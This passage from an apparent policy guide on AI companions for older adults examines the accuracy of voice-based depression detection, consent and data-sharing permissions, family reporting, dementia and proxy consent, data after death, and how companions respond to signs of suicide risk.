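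In a study of 204 people over 60, detection software had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 88% in men, but 73% and 86% in women. Most users of companions in trials and pilots so far have been women, so a buyer should ask for separate figures for women.

Small clinical groups are a bigger weakness. One study recorded telephone calls, the setting most like an automated check-in, from 32 people over 65, only four of whom had depression. The software's sensitivity was 64% and its specificity 78%. The researchers evidently counted utterances rather than people, because 64% can't be a share of four people but is exactly 32 of the 50 utterances recorded from those four speakers. Fifty utterances from four people are weak evidence of how well the software would detect depression in anyone else. Even if it had correctly identified three of the four, its true sensitivity could have been anywhere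 from about 19% to 99%.

Many researchers also recruited patients with depression and matched them with healthy volunteers. Matching helps isolate the effect of depression on the voice, but it leaves out many of the people a council serves, such as those who are bereaved, in pain or a little low. When the phone-call team added people with borderline symptoms in a second study, its software was less accurate at distinguishing them from the healthy group. In several other studies, the depressed group had worse cognitive impairment than the comparison group, so the software may have been partly detecting that impairment. Martínez-Nicolás and colleagues call speech analysis reliable in their summary, but their evidence better supports their conclusion that clinics shouldn't use it for screening until larger and better-controlled studies exist.

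### A larger test on health-plan calls

Most detection software gives each person a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which it raises a flag. A lower threshold finds more depressed people but also wrongly flags more people without depression. Researchers summarise performance at all thresholds with the area under the curve (AUC), where the curve plots sensitivity against the share of people without depression who are wrongly flagged. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen depressed person has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without depression. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

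An AUC of 0.8 means that if you pick one person with depression and one without at random, the software has an 80% chance of giving the higher score to the person with depression. It doesn't mean that 80% of flags are correct, or that the software finds 80% of depressed people.

Karlin and colleagues tested software on 2,007 recorded calls, far more than any study in the review of older adults. Case managers had asked the PHQ-9 questions during each call. The researchers removed that part, left out the ninth question, on self-harm, and had the software estimate the remaining score, out of 24, from the sound and the words of the rest of the conversation. They used 1,336 calls to adjust the software and 671 to test it. Several of the researchers work for Ellipsis Health, which makes the software and ran the analysis, but the company received the test group's questionnaire scores only after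 it had submitted its estimates. That is a valuable safeguard. (The callers had agreed to recording for quality and training, which raises a separate question of consent.)

The abstract gives AUCs of 0.79 to 0.83, and the full results include one of 0.85. The average age was 54 in the first group and 52 in the second. For the 144 people in the test group who were 65 or over, the paper reports an AUC of 0.81 and a sensitivity and specificity of 72% each. But it reports identical figures for every other subgroup in the test, from 344 middle-aged people down to 51 people from the most socially vulnerable areas. Real subgroups almost never match so closely, so the paper probably repeats the figures for the whole test group.

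Other results vary between subgroups and are more encouraging for older people. The software's estimates were wrong by an average of 3.6 points for those over 65, compared with 4.1 for everyone in the test. Still, an error of 3.6 could put someone with a true score of 12 below the usual threshold of 10. The overall improvement on guessing is also modest. If scores followed a bell curve, always guessing the group's average would have given an average error of about 4.8 points.

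The calls may also have been easier to classify than conversations with a companion would be. The software's word analysis covered the case manager's side of the call as well as the member's. A case manager who has just heard worrying answers may offer sympathy or suggest a therapist, and those words would help the software classify the call even with the questionnaire removed. Karlin and colleagues found that the software rated severe depression as milder than it was, perhaps because it had few such cases to learn from. This matters to buyers because missing a severe case is the most harmful error.

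Tests from 2026 have not filled the gap for older adults. Mekulu and colleagues present their word-based model as suitable for assisted living, but they trained and tested it on a set of research interviews that doesn't give participants' ages or cognitive state. The model had an AUC of 0.76 on 47 interviews. They chose a low threshold, which gave a sensitivity of 92% but a specificity of only 57%. *A multimodal feature fusion model integrating voice acoustic features* tested women in China who had just given birth, and reached an AUC of 0.86 from voice alone. It also cites a meta-analysis of 105 speech studies with an average sensitivity of 84% and specificity of 83%. Those averages use the best result from each study, so a buyer should expect lower accuracy in practice. *Using valence and arousal scoring in speech to detect depressive symptoms*, a test with family caregivers, concludes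 that the method needs substantial refinement and trials with larger, more varied groups before clinical use.

### What the errors mean for 1,000 users

A care worker who receives a flag wants to know how likely it is that the person is depressed. That is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who in fact have depression. It depends on how common depression is among the users as well as on the test. With *p* for the share who are depressed:

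positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

The phone-call study's figures are not established, but they can serve as an example. Suppose a council has 1,000 users, of whom 150 are depressed. That rate of 15% is within the 13 to 26% that meta-analyses have estimated for older people. With a sensitivity of 64%, the software finds 96 of the 150 and misses 54. With a specificity of 78%, it wrongly flags 22% of the other 850, or 187 people. The council receives 283 flags, of which 96 are correct, so the positive predictive value is 34%.

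If only 5% are depressed, the software finds 32 people, misses 18 and wrongly flags 209. The positive predictive value falls to 13%, although the software hasn't changed. For the same reason, results from a clinic don't carry over to a council. More than half of the people in the test by Karlin and colleagues scored 10 or more on the questionnaire. With a sensitivity and specificity of 72%, about 77% of flags in that group would be correct. If the council used the same software and 15% of its users were depressed, 31% of flags would be correct.

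The table applies the same calculation to the other results. The counts are for 1,000 users, 150 of them depressed.

| Test | Sensitivity and specificity | Found | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct | The same share if 5% are depressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone calls with four depressed speakers, in Martínez-Nicolás and colleagues | 64%, 78% | 96 | 54 | 187 | 34% | 13% |
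| Women over 60, in Martínez-Nicolás and colleagues | 73%, 86% | 110 | 40 | 117 | 48% | 22% |
| Health-plan calls, Karlin and colleagues | 72%, 72% | 108 | 42 | 238 | 31% | 12% |
| Words only, Mekulu and colleagues | 92%, 57% | 138 | 12 | 366 | 27% | 10% |
| Average of best results from 105 studies | 84%, 83% | 126 | 24 | 145 | 47% | 21% |

In every row, most flags are wrong. That doesn't by itself rule the methods out. The Canadian task force estimates that most of the PHQ-9's flags would be wrong too. A false alarm does little harm if a friendly person phones and asks how things are, but it does much more if the system tells a daughter that her father seems depressed.

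If staff spend 20 minutes on a friendly call to follow up each of the 283 flags in the first row, they need about 94 hours, or two and a half weeks of one person's full-time work. The word-based test finds 42 more depressed people but produces 504 flags, which would take 168 hours. If the software scored everyone weekly and staff followed up every flag, the council would need between two and five full-time workers just to make the calls.

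Relatives may be too reassured by the absence of a flag. In the first row, the software leaves 717 people unflagged, and 54 of them are depressed. An unflagged user therefore still has a 7.5% chance of being depressed, compared with 15% before the test.

### Why repeated calls don't average out the errors

How much weekly calls improve on a single call depends on how errors in one week relate to errors in the next, so a seller who argues that weekly calls will soon detect depression reliably may be wrong.

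Suppose first that errors are unrelated from week to week. A person without depression would have a 78% chance of not being flagged in any given week, and a 0.78 × 0.78 × 0.78 × 0.78 = 37% chance of not being flagged for four weeks. The other 63%, or about 535 of the 850 people, would get at least one false alarm in that time, but only about 2% of depressed people would be missed four weeks in a row.

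In practice, errors are related from week to week because the system hears the same people each time. A woman with a hoarse voice, a strong dialect or Parkinson's disease may be flagged every week, while a cheerful former teacher never is. If all errors persisted like this, the same 22% of people without depression would be flagged every week, and the monthly figure would stay at 22% instead of rising to 63%. The actual figure is probably between the two. A wave of colds, a hot week in which people sleep badly or a software update could also set off dozens of false alarms at once.

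Repeated flags are weaker evidence than they seem, because the same error can cause all of them. A care worker who sees four flags in a row may feel certain, but if hoarseness caused the first, it probably caused the other three. The system may also repeatedly miss the same person, such as a depressed man who says brightly every Monday that he is fine.

Comparing each person with their own earlier recordings avoids some errors, such as mistaking a lifelong hoarse voice for a sign of depression. One study in the review by Martínez-Nicolás and colleagues tried to predict from speech whether older people's depression scores would rise or fall from one week to the next, and reported some success. But many people receive a companion because they already seem low. If someone is depressed when the service begins, their baseline will already be a depressed one, so the software will detect no change.

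### People who say little

Short answers such as "fine" are a familiar problem in check-in calls. *AI health calls fail when conversations stay rigid* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* that examined transcripts from two public services in Seoul, recorded between January and December 2024. One service used a large language model that could hold an open-ended conversation, while the other followed fixed scripts. The researchers divided users by the length of their replies, counted in *eojeol*, the units between spaces in written Korean. Talkative users averaged 1.36 units per turn and quiet users 0.50, which means that many of the quiet users' turns contained no countable word.

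Words for pain, anxiety and resignation were 2.7 to 3.4 times as frequent among the talkative users, even after the researchers adjusted for how much more these users said. Thanks were about equally common in both groups, and talkative users often thanked the caller while describing severe loneliness or chronic pain, so courtesy was no sign that a person was well. A dashboard that counts completed calls will show the same result for a quiet user who says "yes, thank you" and hangs up as for someone who is content.

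Women, the oldest people and users of the open-ended service were more likely to be talkative. Only the talkative users' replies grew longer over repeated calls. Yesil concludes that rigid calls suppress signs of distress. This is plausible, because a script that asks only whether someone has eaten gives them no chance to mention that a friend has died. The study can't prove it, though, because people weren't randomly assigned to the two services. It also doesn't show that the quiet users were hiding distress. Some may have had little to complain about, and people in pain may talk more because they have something to report. The safe reading is that a short, polite answer provides almost no information about mood.

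Short answers are common. *Typologies of older adult engagement with AI check-in calls* (Khor and Choi, 2026) analysed three months of CareCall conversations with 2,727 users in Jeongeup, a rural area of South Korea with few caregivers. It sorted people into six groups using 17 measures, including the share of silence, the variety of words and the emotional tone. The largest group, at 24%, answered reliably but said little. Another 23% were brief and businesslike, and 12% spoke hesitantly. Only 16% were expressive, and 15% were steady and positive. The remaining 9% rarely answered.

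Speech software has the most speech to analyze in the expressive group and the least in the quiet group of about 650 people. A council that reports one sensitivity figure for everyone hides that difference. The software may also produce false positives by treating habitual silence as a symptom.

In *Who is left behind?*, Choi, Khor and colleagues (2026) followed 2,990 people in Jeongeup who had agreed to receive CareCall. Their average age was 78, and each received 12 or 13 calls over three months. Of these people, 11.2% answered none of the calls. Those with lower incomes or more difficulty with everyday activities were more likely not to answer, so the calls failed to reach many who probably needed help.

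More encouragingly, people with more depressive symptoms tended to answer more of their calls, as did people who lived alone. Perhaps the calls gave them company they lacked, or perhaps people who feel bad spend more time at home. In either case, a missed call is poor evidence of depression, though it may be a sign of a fall or a stay in hospital.

In one Jeongeup study, Khor and Choi looked mainly at how people talked and found that the more engaged users were more likely to own a smartphone. In the other, Choi and colleagues counted how often people answered and found that smartphone owners missed more calls. These findings can both be true, because a smartphone owner may be out when the call comes but talkative when at home.

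A council should count depressed users who never answer a call as missed when it works out how many its software finds. If 11.2% of the 150 depressed users in the earlier example never answered, software with a sensitivity of 64% would find 85 of the 150 instead of 96. Its sensitivity among everyone who signed up would be 57%.

### Choosing a method and checking it locally

For a council that wants detection, the most defensible starting point is a questionnaire given at times the user has agreed to. Researchers have studied the PHQ-9 and GDS far more thoroughly than any vocal measure, and a nurse can review the answers with the person. The main weakness of a questionnaire is that people can conceal how they feel. In the study by Karlin and colleagues, five clinicians listened to 42 calls in which the software and the questionnaire disagreed sharply, and their ratings matched the software's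 twice as often as the questionnaire's. This suggests that passive detection can find some people who understate their symptoms. However, the clinicians heard the same recordings as the software and did not see the questionnaire answers, so the same things may have misled both.

A council could use both methods in sequence, with the companion giving the questionnaire only to people flagged by passive detection. Suppose the 283 people flagged in the first example answer a questionnaire that correctly identifies 80% of depressed people and 85% of the others, figures chosen for illustration. It would flag 77 of the 96 depressed people and 28 of the 187 others. About 73% of the remaining flags would be correct, and following them up would take 35 hours instead of 94. But the council would miss 73 of its 150 depressed users, up from 54. The gain in accuracy would be smaller if both tests misclassified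 the same people, as they might with people who have heart failure, which can affect both speech and PHQ-9 scores.

The choice of threshold should depend on who will respond. A council with a team of friendly callers can accept many false alarms in order to miss fewer people. This wouldn't work with one overworked nurse, because the 96 people who need help would wait in the same queue as the 187 who don't.

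Before signing a contract, a buyer should ask for the product's sensitivity and specificity, calculated per person at the threshold the product uses. The figures should come from tests on people over 75 speaking the users' language over an ordinary telephone line. The buyer should also ask how the researchers established who was depressed. If they used a PHQ-9 score, as Karlin and colleagues did, the software was trained to predict questionnaire results and will reproduce the questionnaire's mistakes. An interview by a clinician is a better standard.

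A local check should include people whom the software has not flagged, because any missed cases will be among them. In the first example, a nurse who assessed 100 unflagged people chosen at random would expect to find seven or eight with depression. Finding 20 would mean that the software misses far more cases than the seller claims. The sample should include people who answer in single words or not at all, and the council should repeat the check whenever the company replaces the software.

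## Getting consent and deciding who may see what

Suppose Ruth, who is 82 and lives alone, gets a talking companion from her council. A volunteer sets it up, and she signs a form. She has agreed to company and knows the companion will hear what she says, but she probably doesn't foresee that software could estimate her mood from the length of her pauses or how often she mentions her friends.

### Why one signature is not enough

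The product may change after Ruth signs. Hinshaw's *Deploying AI Companions in Elder Care*, an American law firm's guidance for care providers, notes that vendors update their models, add features and change how they use data for training. An update can add mood inference without changing how the device looks. If the company has kept Ruth's old recordings, it can analyse those too. A rule like ElliQ's, which requires explicit permission for sharing, would not necessarily prevent this, because a company can score someone's mood without sharing the score.

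The law firm recommends short, plain reminders at intervals, since people may not remember what their admission papers said. Many people seem to want such reminders. In *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology*, Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (2022) surveyed 825 American adults (average age 64) about technology that others might use in their care. About 58% were at least somewhat comfortable with their main supporter recording audio at home to detect changes in their brain health. But 76% considered it very or extremely important to get occasional reminders of what a device collects, and 67% wanted their supporter to check whether they had changed their mind. Even more people considered it very or extremely important to be able to pause a device (94%) and to try it before deciding to keep it (84%). People with memory problems did not differ detectably from the rest. The respondents were mostly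 white, highly educated and used to computers, and they judged imagined devices, so the percentages may not hold for a council's users.

A reasonable schedule is to ask for consent at installation, after a two-week trial, and then twice a year. The company should also ask whenever an update adds a new kind of inference or a new recipient of the person's data, and leave the feature off until the person agrees. Asking more often could lead people to agree without listening.

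### Separate permissions

In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (Viranda, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 80 older adults tried a voice assistant for three days and rated, from 1 to 7, how comfortable they would be with various uses of their data. The average was 5.50 for use by the assistant, 5.28 for sharing with clinicians and 5.05 for sharing with care partners such as relatives. Reminiscences (4.59) and voice recordings (4.90) were among the lowest-rated kinds of data, and a companion collects a lot of both.

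The differences in comfort between recipients are small and may partly reflect familiarity, because participants rated sharing on the second day and the assistant's own use on the third. But comfort also depended on which data went to which recipient, so a single tick box cannot record people's preferences. Viranda and colleagues recommend separate permissions that people can revise. For example, someone could let the assistant use her sleep data but keep it out of summaries for relatives.

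A companion needs at least five kinds of permission.

| Permission | What the person agrees to | What happens if they withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The companion listens and replies | The microphone stays off until they want to talk again; they keep the device, its music and its timed reminders |
| Memory | It keeps notes from earlier conversations | The company deletes the notes; the companion still chats but asks more general questions |
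| Mood inference | Software estimates their mood from words, voice or habits | Scoring stops and the company deletes past scores; conversation continues as before |
| Sharing, listed separately for each named person | That person receives a stated kind of information | Reports to that person stop; others continue |
| Research and training | Researchers or the company use recordings to study or improve software | The company removes the recordings from future use; a model already trained on them may keep what it learned, so the form should warn of this |

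Mood inference, data sharing, and the use of data for research or training should be off until the person turns them on. A company should not take the companion away from someone who refuses, even if separate settings cost money or it needs recordings to improve its product. It can instead ask for permission and perhaps charge the council more.

Withdrawing permission from one person can cause trouble in the family. If Ruth stops her daughter Anna's reports in May, Anna will want to know what happened in May. If permissions expired every three months unless Ruth renewed them, she could let Anna's lapse, which would draw less attention. The companion shouldn't ask for permissions itself, because it is hard to refuse a voice that has just said it cares. A council worker or volunteer with no stake in the answer could ask instead.

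### When information moves to a new setting

Permissions alone don't determine which uses are reasonable. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that privacy means information flows as people expect in the setting where they shared it, an idea she calls contextual integrity. A patient who tells a nurse about her nightmares expects the doctor to hear about them, but not her landlord. If the landlord finds out, that violates her privacy, even though the nightmares were never a secret. Whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on whom the information is about, what kind of information it is, who sends it, who receives it and on what terms.

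Karlin and colleagues tested depression software on calls that health-plan members had agreed to let their insurer record "for quality and training purposes". Most members probably expected a supervisor to check how well a case manager had handled the call. Instead, recordings made between 2019 and 2023 went to the software's maker, Ellipsis Health. The same ordinary conversations now had a new recipient and purpose, and they were used to produce a new kind of information, an estimate of depression.

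The researchers did have safeguards. A hospital network's ethics board classed the work as quality improvement, which exempted it from continuing review, and a committee at the insurer's parent company checked it against privacy rules. The insurer already knew the members' PHQ-9 scores, and the study looked back at old calls and didn't affect anyone's care. However, Ellipsis Health removed identifying details only after receiving the recordings, so it had people's voices and whatever they had told a case manager.

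Expectations can be a poor guide if companies shape them. After ten years of mood scoring, people might expect it everywhere. Nissenbaum's response is that a new flow of information must serve the purposes of its setting better than the old one did. Better detection of depression could serve the purposes of a call about someone's health, so many members would probably have accepted the study. But the insurer could have found out whether they did by adding one sentence to the recorded notice. A council that wants to test new software on past conversations with a companion should ask the users first, and leave out those who refuse or don't answer.

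### What a daughter gains and a parent loses

Anna lives three hours away and phones on Sundays. She could learn from a mood report that her mother, Ruth, has been low since Tuesday, and phone early, visit or suggest a doctor. The report might also spare her worry in weeks when nothing is wrong. Ruth benefits too if help comes sooner, but she loses the choice of when and how to tell Anna that she is unhappy. She may have wanted to make up with a friend before mentioning their quarrel, or to be left alone with her sadness on her wedding anniversary. Anna may also start the Sunday call by asking about the mood score, which will often be wrong.

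Monitoring can also change how relatives treat an older person. Berridge and colleagues cite a study of people with dementia and their carers in which sensors and fall detectors led carers to restrict the movements of the people they looked after, take away their privileges and visit them less.

Parents and children also weigh these gains and losses differently. Berridge and Wetle (2019), in *Why older adults and their children disagree about in-home surveillance technology*, interviewed 18 women who received Meals on Wheels and separately interviewed one adult child of each of ten of these women. Among the ten pairs, six mothers and seven children were open to a location tracker, three mothers and six children to activity sensors, and one mother and seven children to a camera. Whenever a pair disagreed, the child favoured the device and the mother opposed it. Three children who were already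 considering a camera said it would not affect their mothers' privacy at all, but their mothers strongly opposed cameras because of privacy.

All ten children expected their mothers not to understand the devices, but every mother could explain each one after hearing a short description. Seven children thought it wasn't important for their mother to understand fully, and nine were confident they could persuade her. One said, "I could get her to do anything I wanted." Someone other than Anna should therefore ask Ruth for permission, while Anna is out of the room.

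The mothers mostly valued privacy because it protected other things they cared about. One said a camera would make her afraid to take forbidden food from the refrigerator. Most worried that monitoring could expose a romance, and some wanted to decide for themselves whether their children knew about a same-sex relationship. A companion that hears everything could reveal such things more easily than a motion sensor.

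The study had only ten pairs, no fathers and few participants who weren't white, so its counts are weak evidence about families in general. None of the devices inferred mood, and the women hadn't used them. Findings from other research are more mixed. *Distance caregiving using smart home technologies* reports interviews with people without siblings who looked after their parents from afar. One saw no need for privacy between relatives, but many others put their parents' wishes above other considerations, and one compared the monitoring to boarding school. *The Speculative Future of Conversational AI for Neurocognitive Disorder Screening* (2026) describes interviews in which younger caregivers worried about privacy more than older people did. It attributes this partly to older Chinese adults tending to know less about protecting their data, so their lack of concern may not be informed acceptance.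 Berridge (2019) found that culture also mattered among people of different backgrounds who used the same monitoring system. A council can't work out Ruth's wishes from her age or her daughter's opinion.

The companion also can't share information with "family" as if it were one person. *Older Adults' and Clinicians' Perspectives on a Smart Health Platform* found that, of 24 older people asked who should see regular reports on their health, nine named a spouse, eight their clinician, seven a son or daughter, and four nobody. Ruth may trust her doctor and only one of her two children with such reports.

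### Three ways to handle reports to relatives

If the companion sends Anna no report, she learns how her mother is by talking to her. This suits a parent who fears that a bad month will restart an argument about moving to a care home. But Anna will worry somewhat more, and if Ruth hides a serious depression, Anna won't learn about it from the companion.

With a user-approved report, Ruth reviews what the companion has written before Anna sees it. On Saturday, the companion might read out a draft saying that she slept badly this week and missed the lunch club. She can send it, remove the mention of the lunch club, add that her hip hurt or keep the whole report private. Editing also lets her add explanations that a score leaves out. However, a depressed person may approve only cheerful reports. Anna should know that her mother edits them, so that she doesn't mistake a good report for a check-up.

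Sharing could also go both ways. *A Glimpse, Not a Gaze* (2026) describes a planned study of parents aged 65 or over and their adult children, in which AI turns each person's day into a simple, abstract sketch. Parent and child each decide whether they would share their own sketch and whether they would like to receive one. Ruth might feel less watched if she could also see that Anna had had a long day and was free at eight. The study has yet to show whether people enjoy this after the novelty wears off.

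Under the third arrangement, the companion contacts someone only when Ruth is in danger. Ruth keeps her ordinary bad days private, and Anna knows that she would hear about an emergency. This works only if Ruth has agreed beforehand on what counts as danger and whom to contact. If the agreement used a vague word like "concern", the company could lower the threshold until Anna was getting mood reports.

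For most people who want relatives involved, the best option is a report that the user approves, plus an alert if the user is in danger. They can also decide in advance when to share more. *Navigating Privacy and Trust* (2025) describes research in which older people wanted to keep control of an AI assistant for as long as possible, but accepted more sharing if their health declined. Ruth could write down what she would count as a decline.

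### When memory and judgement fail

*Ethical Issues Raised by the Introduction of Artificial Companions to Older Adults* (Portacolone, Halpern and colleagues, 2020) examined a product with serious consent problems. The product, a tablet that showed a cartoon dog or cat, was sold for about $400 a month for people with cognitive impairment. The pet chatted, played music and said "I love you". Technicians in Latin America and the Philippines watched and listened through the tablet and typed the pet's words. Users could make the pet sleep, but the tablet could still make spot checks while the pet appeared to be asleep.

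One user, a widower and former computer expert, grew very close to his on-screen dog, Pony. He was reportedly never told about the technicians behind it, and his daughter wondered whether she was tricking him. The pet introduced itself as "an avatar powered by a team of professionals", and a sticker mentioned audio and video streaming, but neither made clear that a stranger was looking through the camera. The developer said, "It's slightly on purpose that the disclosure is slightly vague", and left the details to caregivers. A care provider who used the product avoided dwelling on the person behind the screen for fear of making anxious clients more anxious.

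That worry is the best reason to tell them, because a person hasn't consented to a device if she doesn't know a fact that would make her refuse it. The product did help people by reassuring them at night and assisting with phone calls, and it could detect falls. One man compared it to a nagging wife, yet chose to keep it when staff offered to take it away. Portacolone and colleagues still conclude that the ethical problems outweigh the benefits. They relied on a seminar, two interviews with providers, the company's website and press reports, so they can't say how many users were unaware. Their case involves human operators, but a company's staff may also read or listen to conversations with an AI companion.

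If Ruth develops dementia, the council should judge her capacity separately for each permission. She may be able to decide whether she wants a doll on her table long after she can no longer understand what it means to train software on her voice. Care workers could borrow a simple check from Berridge and Wetle, who described a device to each woman, then asked her to explain in her own words what it collected, who would receive the information and how. Their participants showed no signs of cognitive decline, so a worker may need to explain more slowly to Ruth, at a good time of day, and try again another morning. Ruth also has to understand what a report could lead to, such as a conversation about moving. If she can't understand this about mood reports, she can still decide whether to have the doll for company.

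Ruth can prepare for this by stating her wishes early. *Advance Planning for Technology Use in Dementia Care* describes Let's Talk Tech, a web program that a person with early Alzheimer's disease completes with a relative or other care partner. It explains several technologies, prompts a discussion of when the person would want them, and records the answers, which the two can revise later. *LET’S TALK TECH* (Berridge, 2024) reports that in a pilot with 29 pairs, care partners afterwards knew more about the person's preferences and felt better prepared to decide. The pilot doesn't show whether they follow those preferences years later. People also can't consent in advance to inferences that companies haven't yet invented, so the record should include reasons that will still be useful when the products have changed, such as "I don't want Anna to know every time I'm sad."

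Proxy consent applies when Ruth can't make a particular decision and hasn't already settled it. The proxy should ask what Ruth would have chosen, which ethicists call substituted judgement, rather than what is most convenient or even what the proxy thinks best for her. This is difficult even for loving relatives. Berridge and Wetle cite a study of 266 people with mild to moderate dementia and their caregivers, which found that caregivers consistently underestimated how much the person cared about autonomy, control and other values. Anna also has a conflict of interest if she is both Ruth's proxy and the person who wants the mood reports. Someone else, such as another relative or an independent advocate, should approve her access to them.

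Ruth's reactions still matter after a proxy has signed for her. She may cover the doll with a towel, turn it to the wall, push it away or become agitated when it speaks. Staff should then switch it off, look for a simple cause such as the volume, and perhaps offer it again another day. If she keeps refusing, they should remove the companion. Portacolone and colleagues point to medical research, where investigators remind participants with cognitive impairment that they are in a study and seek their assent, which is their willingness to take part even if they can't legally consent. Companions could follow the same practice, with a short weekly reminder that this is a machine and of who receives information from it.

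The hardest case is someone who once refused all monitoring and now seems delighted with a companion that monitors her. Portacolone and colleagues note that dementia can change what a person wants, and leave open which wishes should prevail. Separate permissions for conversation, mood inference and reports avoid much of the conflict, because she can talk to the companion with the other two turned off, as she once asked. A conflict remains only if she had refused the companion itself. In that case, it seems cruel to remove something that gives her pleasure every day, unless she would have found the companion degrading.

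### Pressure to say yes

Before Jan Worrell got her ElliQ, her relatives had suggested that she move. A person in her position may agree to monitoring because she hears it would let her stay at home and she dreads moving. Berridge and colleagues, drawing on Nissenbaum, argue that plenty of settings and a valid consent form don't make a practice ethical if people have no acceptable alternative.

Before accepting such a bargain, someone should ask what the family fears. If they fear a fall at night, a pendant alarm might help, but a mood report won't. If Ruth's daughter fears that Ruth is lonely, regular visits would do more than a record of her loneliness. Families sometimes ask for every kind of monitoring at once because they are frightened, but a specific fear usually justifies only one kind.

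Subsidies create similar pressure. Now that some public programmes pay for companions, a poor person may have to choose between a monitored device and none. Medicaid had begun to pay for home monitoring in some states, and Berridge and Wetle report that its managers expected conflict within families and struggled to decide when it would be ethical to side with the caregiver. A useful test is whether the device needs a given permission to do what the programme is paying for. By this test, a programme can fairly require users of a fall detector to accept fall detection, but not require users of a companion to accept mood scoring, because the device can provide company without it.

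Health plans could use the data to raise premiums or deny coverage. Berridge (2021) lists this as a common risk when monitoring reveals that someone doesn't follow medical advice or does risky things. A contract should rule this out, because Ruth can't judge the risk from a cheerful robot's questions about her tablets.

People should be able to refuse the companion as well as the monitoring. Portacolone and Feddoes (2023), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Play a Role in Cultivating Social Connections*, argue that programmes should offer such help only to consenting people who want a richer social life, since some older adults are happy in solitude. They describe a self-declared recluse with cognitive impairment who, for company, liked to sit in a crowded place and watch other people. If nobody refuses, a council should check whether its staff have made it awkward to say no.

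### Visitors and other people in the room

Ruth can consent for herself, but not for the granddaughter who confides that she is pregnant or the home-care aide who spends every morning in her home. *Needs of Lung Cancer Patients Receiving Immunotherapy* reports that patients feared home monitoring would intrude on relatives and guests. Participants in *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring* also wondered who in the home should be included.

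Recording visitors can sometimes protect the user. Providers interviewed by Portacolone and colleagues said the tablet's technicians could warn them about negligent aides. But a mood companion is a poor way to supervise staff, and an aide who is recorded all day for that purpose should know beforehand.

A pause button and a light that shows when the microphone is on would let Ruth and her guests decide together when the device listens. Companies worry that people will forget to turn a device back on. Berridge and colleagues suggest a timer that gives a signal and then restarts it. Software could instead try to keep only Ruth's speech, but it would have to recognise her voice and would sometimes keep a visitor's by mistake. Scheduled phone calls largely avoid the problem because nothing listens between calls.

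Ruth will also talk about people who aren't there, such as her sister. Her sister can't consent to every story Ruth tells about her, just as she couldn't if Ruth kept a diary. That is acceptable as long as the story stays in the conversation. If the company wants to train a model on it, it should first remove anything that could identify the sister.

### Data left after death

If Ruth dies, the company may still hold two years of recordings, notes and mood scores, and her daughter Anna may ask for them. The records could comfort Anna, but they could also suggest that Ruth's mood was lowest after each of Anna's visits, and Anna could no longer ask her whether the scores were right.

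There is little agreement on what should happen to such data. Clara Xie, a doctoral student in computer science who is studying the question with older people, said, "We don't know the answers" (Sweatman, 2026, *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI*). Another project, at the University of Manitoba, is about planning for digital records in general. After hearing about it, a woman who already had a will considered naming a "digital heir" (Macintosh, 2026, *U of M researchers studying ‘digital legacy planning’*).

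An heir could receive some records and not others. Ruth might leave Anna her stories about the war but want her mood scores destroyed. Ruth also needs to decide separately what happens to her voice, because companies can now build chatbots that imitate the dead. *AI 'ghosts' can comfort mourners* (Hulick, 2026) describes a small study suggesting that such a chatbot can feel real when it fits emotionally, even if it gets facts wrong. An incomplete set of companion recordings might therefore be enough to make one, and Ruth may hate the idea.

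The simplest time to ask a user what should happen to her data after she dies is when she sets her other permissions. If she doesn't answer, the company should keep the data after her death only for a short period, long enough for relatives or a coroner to raise a legitimate need for it, and then delete it. A council that lends out robots should also wipe each one before lending it again, and get written confirmation that the company has deleted its own copy of the data.

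## Responding when someone seems depressed or at risk

Ruth can decide in advance what her companion may notice and whom it may tell, but the companion still has to respond when she says something worrying. Messaging her daughter Anna about a bad night would be intrusive, but Ruth could die if she says she has taken an overdose and the companion offers only sympathy.

### Six responses and who decides on each

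The table lists the possible responses, from the least intrusive to the most.

| Response | What should trigger it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Listen | Any mention of sadness, loss or a bad day | Ruth, who chooses the subject and can drop it |
| Ask openly | A remark that could mean several things | The companion asks, and Ruth decides whether to answer |
| Offer information | A problem that has lasted a couple of weeks, or a request for advice | Ruth decides whether to hear it and what to do with it |
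| Offer to contact someone | Ruth says she is struggling, or needs help that she can't easily arrange | Ruth chooses the person and approves the message |
| Notify a person agreed in advance | Thoughts of suicide, or another condition that Ruth wrote down, such as not eating for a day | Ruth, when she made the agreement; a trained person checks the case first if there is time |
| Call emergency services | Ruth has harmed herself, says she is about to, or seems dangerously ill | A trained person, or the companion itself if it can't reach one within minutes |

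Ruth makes the decision in the first four cases, and in the fifth she made it earlier, when she was well. Only an emergency call can go ahead against her wishes, so it needs the strongest evidence. The law may also require some providers to contact someone. When the danger is clear, the companion should go straight to the appropriate response, without trying milder ones first.

If software that analyses Ruth's voice or habits flags her, the companion should at most ask her a question, because most such flags are wrong. If she misses a call, the companion can't ask her anything, so somebody should check on her.

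AI companions should probably offer to contact someone more often than they do. Madrid's city council has an AI system called PALOMA that phones people over 75 who live alone and asks about loneliness and social needs. According to ICT&health's *When no one calls, AI does* (2026), its pilot completed more than 2,000 conversations, and 646 people asked municipal services to follow up. The figure doesn't show how many of them got useful help, but nearly a third of the people who talked to the system were willing to ask for a person, knowing that a call would follow.

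A companion should offer only help that is available. ICT&health warns that generative AI can make promises it cannot keep, and it is cruel to say "someone will be with you soon" at three in the morning if the council's team starts at nine. The council has to decide who answers at night before the first companion is delivered. If nobody does, the companion should say so and offer to connect Ruth to a crisis helpline.

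### When an older person hints at suicide

Older people who are thinking about suicide may not mention it directly. *Large language models for late-life depression* lists less direct signs, including hopelessness, feeling like a burden, withdrawing from treatment, putting one's affairs in order and saying that life is no longer worth living. Some people refuse food or medicine, or say they hope not to wake up. Relatives and doctors can easily mistake these signs for an understandable reaction to age, illness or bereavement, and miss the danger.

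Most of these signs also appear when there is no danger. A man of 84 might rewrite his will and label the family photographs after his wife's death out of consideration for his children. A woman may discuss a drug with her doctor and stop taking it because it makes her sick and helps her little. Plenty of people say they don't want to be a burden when they mean they would rather take a taxi than ask for a lift, and some religious people say cheerfully that they are ready to go.

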